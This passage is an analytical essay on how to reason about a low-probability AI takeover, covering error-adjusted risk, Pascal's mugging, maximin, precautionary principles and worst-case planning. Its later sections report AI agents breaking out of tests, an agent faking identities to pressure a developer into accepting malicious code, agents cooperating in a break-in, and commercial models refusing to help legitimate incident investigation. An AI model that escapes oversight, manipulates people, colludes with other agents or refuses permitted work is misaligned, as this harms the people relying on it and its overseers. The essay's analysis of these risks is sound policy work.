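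### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

A critic might hope to avoid these problems by finding a very strong argument that the risk is negligible. The argument's reliability would then matter more than the risk estimate it produces.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability *on the assumption that its own argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If X happens, then either A is true or it isn't, so the chance of X is the chance of "X and A" plus the chance of "X and not A". The chance of "X and A" is the chance that A is true times the chance of X given A, and the same goes for the other half. So

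P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a critic argues that the chance of a single-AI takeover is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 2%. The first half of the formula gives 0.95 in a million, and the second half gives 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.1%, a thousand times the critic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the critic improved the argument until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 0.1%.

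The formula also applies to pessimistic estimates. If an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 2%, the overall risk is about 76%. As Ord and colleagues note, allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

One way to judge whether 5% is a fair allowance for error is to look at how often careful people make mistakes. One analysis of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one kind of lithium.

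Safety arguments can fail too. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The calculation had about thirty steps. Even if each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's having survived natural collisions of the same kind, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. With this flaw corrected, the estimated risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

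*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to court cases about such experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one), but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a slip. An outsider's rebuttal usually involves little calculation, so errors are more likely in the theory or the model. Hanson's theory that firms learn mostly from one another is well tested on human firms, but it may be a poor model of a laboratory whose researchers are copies of one AI. On the other side of the debate, Kokotajlo made a modelling error when he confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and he took some time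 to find it. Arguments about economics and politics rest on weaker theories and fewer tests than collider physics does. A 5% chance that an outsider's rebuttal is seriously wrong is therefore a favourable estimate, and 20% would not be unfair.

### Where the 2% comes from

The obvious objection is that this formula produces a residual risk for any fear. Somebody may fear that the next full moon will end civilisation. Astronomers have excellent reasons to say that it won't, but anyone can claim a 5% chance that they are wrong and a 2% risk if they are. The formula then gives the full moon the same residual risk as AI.

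Ord and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Their main answer is that nobody can describe how it would do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer resolves the pencil case and shows that the conclusion depends on the risk given error, which they call the most difficult part of the formula to estimate.

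The table gives the total risk for different values, when the critic's own argument gives one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if wrong: 0.01% | Risk if wrong: 2% | Risk if wrong: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.002% | 0.4% | 4% |

A person who wants to use 2% therefore has to support it with reasons that don't depend on the failed rebuttal. Saying that we know little and should be humble isn't enough. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and decides that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years below 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Treating ignorance as a reason for 5% makes every unlikely disaster look likely. Someone who gave a 0.1% chance to each of ten thousand unrelated disasters would expect about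 ten to happen, and could soon check whether that was reasonable against a list of past fears.

An error in the rebuttal also does not show that the takeover argument is right. The collider physicists reached a true conclusion through faulty reasoning, and a critic of the takeover argument may do the same. If Hanson is wrong about how firms learn, one system may get far ahead, but the rest of the takeover argument still has to hold.

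That suggests a way to support the 2%. Suppose the rebuttal of the premise about a large lead fails completely. We can then estimate how likely each of the other four premises is, assuming the earlier ones hold. If people have a 50% chance of building AI far above human ability, a large lead has a 40% chance of bringing overwhelming power, resistance has a 40% chance of failing, and the AI's aims have a 25% chance of conflicting with human control, the product is 2%. Critics can dispute any of these figures, which have all the weaknesses of Carlsmith's. But each figure refers to something people can study, such as how long factories take to build or how AI agents behave when nobody is watching, while a believer in the dangerous moon could not supply even the first figure.

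New evidence can also change the estimated risk if the rebuttal is wrong, without changing how likely the rebuttal is to be right. The Hugging Face incident, for example, is a reason to somewhat raise the estimated probability that resistance would fail.

The critic can reduce the other factor by finding a second argument. If two rebuttals each have a 5% chance of error and fail independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the total risk in the example drops from 0.1% to about 0.005%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used three arguments, each covering the possibility that the one before it was wrong. Physicists first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. They then argued that black holes that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either take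 longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed certain stars that we can still see.

Critics of AI takeover also have several arguments, but the objections about lead and resistance tend to be right or wrong together. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the chance that both are wrong is 2.5%, and the total falls only to 0.05%. An argument based on the slowness of factories would lower the total more, because it could hold even if one laboratory were years ahead.

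Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the critic's estimate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Someone who accepts the method, gives a good rebuttal a 5–20% chance of error and thinks the risk given error is 2–20% gets a total of 0.1–4%. That range covers only the single-AI takeover, so the risk from routes the rebuttal never addressed has to be added.

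## Rules for deciding when the worst outcome is unlikely

Suppose a planner accepts a good rebuttal of the single-AI takeover argument, allows for the chance that the rebuttal is wrong, and arrives at a probability of 0.1%, the low end of that range. She still has to decide what to do. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several rules for such decisions, mostly while thinking about climate change, chemicals or charity. The rules' recommendations differ most when an outcome would be terrible but is unlikely, and nobody is sure what the available measures would achieve.

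### Expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of rational choice. Its simplest version is *expected value theory*. To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total. A protective measure is therefore worth buying if

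reduction in probability × loss > cost of the measure

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. A measure that cuts the risk from 0.10% to 0.09% removes one chance in 10,000, so it is worth up to $10 billion. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49.99% would be worth the same, because only the change in risk matters in this calculation.

But if the measure raises the risk from 0.10% to 0.11%, it does $10 billion of damage on top of its price. A law that slows down careful laboratories might do this by letting a careless one take the lead. If there is a 60% chance that the measure helps and a 40% chance that it backfires by the same amount, it is worth $2 billion on average. At 45% and 55%, it is worth minus $1 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the possible benefit and the possible damage would both be ten times larger,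 so a measure that was harmful on average would still be harmful.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, explains the traditional argument for maximizing expected value, which is that someone who faces the same gamble often enough will almost certainly get an average result close to its expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also considers a series of decisions, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

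But the series has to be very long. A planner who took a thousand measures like the one above, each against a different danger, would have only about a 10% chance of ever preventing a catastrophe. Wilkinson's answer to this kind of worry is that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so measures that are each unlikely to help can still do good collectively. This answer works well for house fires but much less well for a takeover, because people would have few decisions left to make afterward.

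The essay *Expected Utility Maximization* defends the rule's most unpopular feature, which is that it can recommend options that will almost certainly fail. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the planner would spend billions on a measure that made no difference. People who buy fire insurance are in much the same position, and few of them feel cheated if they never need it.

A planner may also dislike risk. She might prefer saving ten lives for certain to an even chance of saving nine or eleven, although the average is the same. Expected utility theory allows for this by giving large losses more than proportional weight. If she thinks that losing $100 trillion is 20,000 times as bad as losing $10 billion, rather than 10,000 times, the measure is worth about $20 billion to her instead of $10 billion.

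### Pascal's mugging

Expected value theory fails most badly when someone can make the stakes as large as they like. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected return is 100 days, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been a billion times more sceptical, the mugger could have got the same result by promising a billion times as many days.

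Pascal's mistake, if it is one, relies on a principle called *fanaticism*. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any value v, however large, there is some larger value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, since V only has to be larger than v ÷ ε.

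Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like Pascal's mugging will very probably end up needlessly poor, because a human life is too short for such unlikely bets to succeed.

Whether a probability is very small depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose the planner ignores anything less likely than one in a million. If she divides her 0.1% risk of takeover into 10,000 equally likely scenarios that differ in month and method, each has a chance of one in 10 million. She would then ignore them all, and so the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore a risk no longer care whether it gets smaller or whether the outcome gets worse.

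In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes, except to break ties. Dividing up a scenario no longer matters, because its parts stay together in the ranking. But Beckstead and Thomas also show that a deeper problem remains.

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ten-year ticket with a 99.9% chance of working, then offers to exchange that for a hundred-year ticket with about a 99.8% chance. Every exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

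Every theory has an implausible implication about these exchanges. A *reckless* theory implies that one should make them all. A *timid* theory implies that one should refuse at least one, giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third option is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas point out that losses produce the same puzzle. If a theory is reckless about losses, it implies that one should accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of enough additional years.

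Wilkinson thinks recklessness is the least bad choice. One simple way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that further good things count for less as the total approaches the limit. But then the value of a risky rescue today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd. He also distrusts our instincts about small probabilities. He cites one study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence wrong one time in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

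These are good reasons to distrust any simple way of refusing the mugger, but they don't oblige anybody to pay him. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. If Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion is a hundred times too high, he would only break even by paying, and nobody can tell two such probabilities apart by thinking about them. Mistakes can go in either direction, but when a stranger chooses the size of the promise so that the calculation favours paying him, it makes sense to be especially suspicious of the calculation.

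### Does takeover belong among the muggings?

Most people who fear an AI takeover don't rely on tiny probabilities, as Pascal's mugger does. Hubinger's figure is above 10%, and even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave 0.12%. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious upper limit for Pascalian probabilities, because people routinely insure against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, or pay to reduce them. Airlines, for example, reasonably plan for engine failure. Critics may well think Hubinger's figure is far too high, but that is a disagreement about AI, not decision theory.

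However, the probability of a takeover differs from the probability that a given action will prevent one. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she holds that there would still be a case for protecting the distant future even if we ignored tiny probabilities. Whether that is true depends on which probability we ignore. Our planner's measure changes the risk by one in 10,000, but if a million donors fund it together, each may change the risk by only one in 10 billion. If every donor ignores a probability that small, the measure won't be funded.

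The sensible solution is surely to judge the programme as a whole. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies similar reasoning to car journeys. The chance of dying in a crash is minute on a single trip but about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, and habitually wearing a seatbelt reduces that lifetime risk. The post concludes that such habits don't justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit.

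Some arguments about AI are Pascal's muggings, which use a tiny chance of affecting something enormously valuable to justify a demand. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and defends the request with plausible claims about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. A planner can guard against such arguments by checking how large the stakes must be for them to work. She doesn't need the mugger's reasoning to justify a measure that is worth its price when a takeover is counted as a $100 trillion loss, but she relies on something much closer to it if the measure is worth its price only when she counts quadrillions of people who may live in the distant future.

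Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a low objective chance, such as winning a lottery, from a low degree of belief that reflects ignorance of how the world works. One can defend ignoring either kind. The planner's 0.1% is the second kind, but she shouldn't ignore it, because it reflects more than ignorance.

### Maximin

Some rules ignore probabilities. One is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this can't be right in general. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors A, because 6 is more than 5. It does so even if there is a 99% chance of the circumstances in which A yields 7 and B yields 15, which gives A an expected value of 6.99 and B 14.9.

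The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls in 2006:

1. The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or have only very shaky estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are in some sense realistic.

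Buying insurance is his everyday example. The premium hardly matters to the buyer, and losing the house without compensation would be a disaster.

The takeover case easily meets the third condition, and anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of risk estimates will think it meets the first. The dispute over takeover is about the fourth. The second is the hardest to meet. If advanced AI could cure common cancers, people with cancer would care a great deal about that gain. A planner can't assume on their behalf that the gain is a luxury, although she could argue that no number of cures would compensate for permanently losing control of the world.

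Maximin also requires an option with a guaranteed minimum, and a measure that only makes the catastrophe less likely doesn't provide one. Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem. One group of scientists thinks that adding iron acetate will save the lake, a second thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12, and harm to animals that drink the treated water as −5.

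| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, while the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to pick the choice that could fall short of the best alternative by the least. Doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than treating the lake, while treating it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so under this rule the lake should be treated. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes missed benefits into account. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. His definition is fair, but it seems a poor reason to leave a possibly curable lake untreated.

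*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two easily confused motives: a dislike of unclear probabilities, and the belief that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when the probabilities are clear. The paper considers the second a better foundation, and shows that it can also support rules that give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. Such a rule seems much better for our planner than pure maximin, because she can give the catastrophe more weight and still take into account that one measure makes it less likely than another does.

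### The precautionary principle

Governments have adopted looser rules under the name of the *precautionary principle*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and tells people to take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity.

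Carter and Peterson think the different versions of the precautionary principle share a logical core. Each specifies how bad a threat must be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what to do in response. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim to have found such a core, arguing that no single formula can capture practices as varied as those that keep ships and aircraft safe. *The precautionary principle* treats the principle as advice to compare the feasible alternatives and include uncertain outcomes when setting up a decision. This modest reading is easy to accept, but it offers no further help to a planner who has already done both.

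Another version adjusts the evidence instead of the decision. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that someone who always discounts reassuring evidence will gradually form a false picture of the world. Their objection seems right. If the planner raises her estimate of the catastrophe's probability out of caution and then also gives the catastrophe extra weight in her decision, she counts the same caution twice.

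The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a strong version of it forbids every option. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal burning, which also kills people, so the principle would forbid both nuclear power and the ban. It seems to give clear instructions only because people overlook some of the dangers. AI raises the same problem, because allowing it might lead to a takeover, but banning it might leave people without a defence against an engineered disease.

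Sunstein still accepts a narrower version of the principle, in which it can make sense to take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even when regulators can't judge its probability reliably. He compares this to paying for a margin of safety. How large the margin should be depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, what the measures cost, and what new risks they create. This version avoids paralysis, but regulators again have to do most of the weighing that the principle seemed to make unnecessary.

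The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep the principle and remove the contradiction by requiring precautions to be *proportional*, which means they must meet two conditions. *Consistency* requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also forbid it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Consistency prevents people from applying a low standard of evidence to the danger and a high one to the side effects of the precaution. If a speculative story about takeover is enough to justify restricting AI, then an equally speculative story about harm from the restrictions counts against them. A planner who wants to avoid this result can raise the standard for both and check whether the case for takeover still meets it.

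### When a bare possibility counts

The lowest standard of evidence requires only that something *could* happen. Hansson calls an argument that starts from this fact alone a mere-possibility argument. In 2002 Neil Manson examined one such argument, the principle that if an activity might lead to a catastrophe, we should take precautions however unlikely the catastrophe is. He called this the catastrophe principle. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager on God and has the same flaw, which is that the recommended action might also lead to disaster. God might punish people who believe out of self-interest, and a measure against global warming might cause economic turmoil that ends in nuclear war. Nobody can prove that it wouldn't, so the principle also requires precautions against that measure.

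Hansson thinks we should take some possibilities seriously even without a numerical probability. He first tests for symmetry by asking whether the opposite effect is just as possible, and whether the feared effect would be just as possible if we acted differently. If the answer to either question is yes, the possibility gives us no reason to prefer one action to another. The danger of dropping a pencil cancels out in this way. A possibility that remains after these tests deserves more weight if the activity is new, if its effects have no clear limits in space or time, or if it disturbs a complex system that is in balance.

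David Resnik, another philosopher of science, requires a threat to be *plausible*, but not necessarily probable. Scientists might support its plausibility by pointing to a known mechanism or a similar case, and still think it will almost certainly never happen. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, similarly allows rational people to ignore outlandish possibilities, such as a magician from another dimension, but doesn't count a warlord who might keep an improbable promise as outlandish.

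By these standards, takeover is more than a bare possibility. The technology is new, copies of a system can spread anywhere, and the July 2026 incident involved one mechanism for takeover, cooperation among AI agents, on a smaller scale. A powerful AI might also save humanity from some other catastrophe, but the two possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely and equally large. With $100 trillion at stake, a difference in probability of a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion. The calculation therefore has to include the possibility of rescue, with reasons for its size and, as with takeover, an explanation of how it could happen.

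### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

So far, the $100 trillion has stood for a catastrophe of known size. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, asked what happens if nobody knows how bad things could get. His answer depends on *fat tails*. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

Ignorance alone can greatly raise the probability we should assign to an extreme outcome. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If we know its average and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies), the chance of a value at least ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 10²³. If we have to estimate both from only four observations, the chance that the next value is at least ten estimated standard deviations above the estimated average is about one in 700.

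Weitzman combined a fat tail with the ordinary assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. As a simplified example, suppose that losing 90% of everything people consume does 10 units of harm, losing 99% does 100 units, losing 99.9% does 1,000, and so on. Suppose also that the probabilities of these losses are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, falling tenfold at each step. Each step then adds 0.1 units to the expected harm, and because there is no last step, the total is infinite. If the probabilities fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would be about 0.11 units.

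This is the idea behind Weitzman's *dismal theorem*. Under such conditions, expected utility theory sets no limit on how much people should give up today to protect the future. Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has. He concluded that the usual cost-benefit studies, which focus on the most likely outcomes, can be badly misleading, because the answer may depend almost entirely on assumptions about the worst ones.

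William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn and change course in time. He also objected to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Anyone who believed this would pay almost anything to remove the slightest chance of ruin from any source, which nobody does.

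Nordhaus is right about the infinity, but the result still depends on where we cap the harm. In the example, the expected harm is 0.3 units if we cap the loss at 99.9% and 0.6 if we cap it at 99.9999%, so the amount people should pay doubles because of an assumption about outcomes that hardly anyone can picture. For AI, Nordhaus's point about learning matters more. A fast takeoff would leave little time to learn, so Weitzman's argument is stronger if progress is sudden.

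### One measure under every rule

Suppose the planner's 0.1% is the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and a measure against it costs $5 billion. Some analysts think the measure would cut the risk to 0.09%, some think it would do nothing, and some think it would backfire and raise the risk to 0.11%. If h is the chance that it helps and b is the chance that it backfires, its expected benefit is (h − b) × $10 billion.

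| Rule | Should she take the measure? |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes, if h is more than 50 points above b |
| The same, with the catastrophe counted double | Yes, if h is more than 25 points above b |
| Ignoring probabilities below one in a million | As for expected value |
| Fanaticism, with unlimited value at stake | Yes, if h is above b by any margin |
| Maximin | No |
| Minimax regret | No, if backfiring is a serious possibility; otherwise yes |
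| Rio version | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but the measure must be cost-effective |
| Wingspread version | Yes, though the measure may need a precaution of its own |
| Sunstein's version | Probably, if the risk of backfiring looks much smaller than the benefit |
| Steel's version | Yes, if the evidence for backfiring falls below the standard that the danger meets, and nothing cheaper would do |
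| Dismal theorem | At almost any price if h is above b, and at no price if it is below |

A planner using maximin, which people think of as the most cautious rule, would reject the measure even if every analyst agreed that it reduced the risk. The catastrophe would remain possible, so her worst case with the measure is a catastrophe plus a wasted $5 billion. She would accept a measure that removed the risk completely and left people with an acceptable life, and would spend far more than $5 billion on it. Minimax regret comes closer to ordinary caution, but she would reject the measure under this rule if there were any credible chance, however small, that it would backfire.

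Suppose the planner settles on a 60% chance that the measure helps and a 20% chance that it backfires. The expected benefit is $4 billion, which is $1 billion less than the measure costs, so a planner using expected value would reject it. If the planner counts the catastrophe double, the benefit rises to $8 billion and the measure is worth adopting. Here two sensible people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the measure, because one of them cares more about the worst case.

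If the measure has a 40% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the planner's attitude to risk no longer matters. The expected benefit is zero however much weight she gives the catastrophe. She would do better to look for another measure, or to find out which analysts are right about this one.

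## Choosing measures when the analysts disagree

People who prepare for floods, epidemics and reactor accidents also have to act before the experts agree. They usually pick a bad scenario, prepare for it, and accept that something worse could still happen, so how they pick the scenario matters a lot.

### Which extremes to plan for

British officials describe each national risk by its *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They give that scenario the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance within five years.

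The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older description of the method, in which officials generally leave out any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Spread evenly over 25 years, the planner's 0.1% risk of takeover would be 4 in 100,000 a year, which is high enough to include. But officials may also leave out a risk because they lack the evidence to assess it, and that is roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about takeover.

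*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report, calls the reasonable worst-case scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. The department that writes the scenario also has to prepare for it, so it has a reason to leave out anything too expensive to prepare for. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the committee, Sam Hilton complained that officials had based the influenza scenario on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, and not just on how bad influenza could be. He also objected to impact scores that stop at 5. On such a scale, a severe pandemic and the permanent loss of human control would get the same score.

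Covid showed the danger of planning for the wrong scenario. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled that officials had expected an influenza pandemic and had said that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, Covid had killed about 211,000. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health-service trusts, reports the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticisms that planners relied too much on the influenza scenario and focused more on coping with the disease than on stopping its spread. The inquiry recommends that governments compare a range of scenarios for each risk and plan for prevention too (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *About this module*). This advice also suits AI, because someone who prepared only for the ending of *AI 2027* would buy air filters but have no plan for companies that stop checking what their AI does.

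Officials partly avoid the problem by planning for consequences that many disasters share. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) calls this approach "cause-agnostic". A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI has cut the power, so analysts don't need to agree on the probability of a takeover before the hospital buys a generator.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years, but they also consider how it could worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said the government's separate register of AI risks includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

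Nuclear engineers instead plan around *design-basis accidents*, which a plant must withstand without releasing more radiation than the regulator allows. The classic example is a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers must also assume that outside power fails and one piece of safety equipment doesn't work. Traditionally, they paid much less attention to accidents beyond the design basis.

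Two accidents show the limits of the method. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit in 2011 was about 14 metres high. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and a fairly small leak, a kind of accident that had received less attention than a large pipe break. So a plant can be ready for a very bad accident and still fail in a milder one. After Fukushima, American regulators made plants keep portable pumps and generators, which can help cool the reactor whatever has stopped the normal cooling.

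An AI company could also adopt a design basis, such as requiring its safeguards to hold even if the model is misaligned and one monitoring system fails. Engineers can test this requirement without estimating how likely misalignment is, though someone still has to decide how capable a model the safeguards must withstand.

In his 2010 essay "Worst-Case Thinking", the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the cruder habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objected that people who do this weigh an action's risks but not its benefits, and demand proof that the worst outcome is impossible. The habit also rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. Like the strong precautionary principle, it can count against every option. For example, planes that fly through volcanic ash may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs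 for transplant may arrive too late.

These objections are fair, but they don't apply equally to every kind of worst-case planning. British officials estimate how likely their scenario is and look for proportionate preparations, so they aren't treating it as certain. Schneier's criticism does apply to someone who wants to ban a technology because nobody can prove it safe.

### Good and bad reasons to assume the worst

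Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the aims people intend, often assume the worst about the systems they study. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that they do this for several reasons, which they often confuse. He admits that he got one of his own arguments wrong until the day before he wrote the post.

One reason is that a hostile AI may look for the weak spot, so a safeguard with one serious flaw may be almost useless. Another is that most of the options may be bad. If a thousand possible AI models would pass the same test and 900 of them have harmful aims, a pass provides little reassurance, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

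Researchers may also want a solution that works everywhere. A cryptographer assumes that a spy reads every message, although spies read very few, because a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier conditions. One reader of the post commented that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one.

The last reason is that work can do the most good in a case that is unlikely. Suppose a piece of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40% if alignment is hard, but only from 1% to 0.7% if it is easy. Even if there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, the research prevents more than three times as much expected harm in the hard case (10% × 10 points, compared with 90% × 0.3 points). A researcher can therefore spend all her time on the hard case without thinking it likely.

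These are good reasons for choosing a research problem or testing a safeguard, but poor reasons for raising one's estimate of the danger. The cryptographer, for example, would be wrong to treat her working assumption as evidence that spies are everywhere.

OpenAI has used a precautionary assumption when deciding how to release its products. Its safety rules set thresholds, called High and Critical, for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the Critical threshold.

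The August precaution seems to have been right, at least by OpenAI's own later judgement. We know less about biology, because the laboratory trial with novices, which used models from the same summer, was too small to settle the matter. The rule gives companies a reason to test well, because a company that tests its models badly can rule out little and so has to add safeguards. Its weakness is that the company decides for itself what it has ruled out. The safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the break-in.

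Planners can also rehearse a bad scenario without deciding how likely it is. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran tabletop exercises about a sudden loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. An exercise like this can reveal a gap cheaply, though it can't show that the scenario will happen, since its organisers wrote it. The gap was real, because a year later OpenAI had no monitor running on the tests from which its agents broke out.

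The institute also grades real events on a scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental breakdown of control. It puts the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2. In one, from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused. In all the incidents the institute examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a way to reach the internet. A company can fix all three problems whatever it believes about takeover.

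### Resilience or nonproliferation

Some measures are harder to agree on. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can't simply compromise between the two camps, because a defence against one danger may make another worse. Having only a few developers, whom governments can watch closely, helps if the danger is a superintelligence. But if the danger comes from people who misuse AI to attack, spy on or exploit others, it concentrates power and leaves everybody else with weaker defences.

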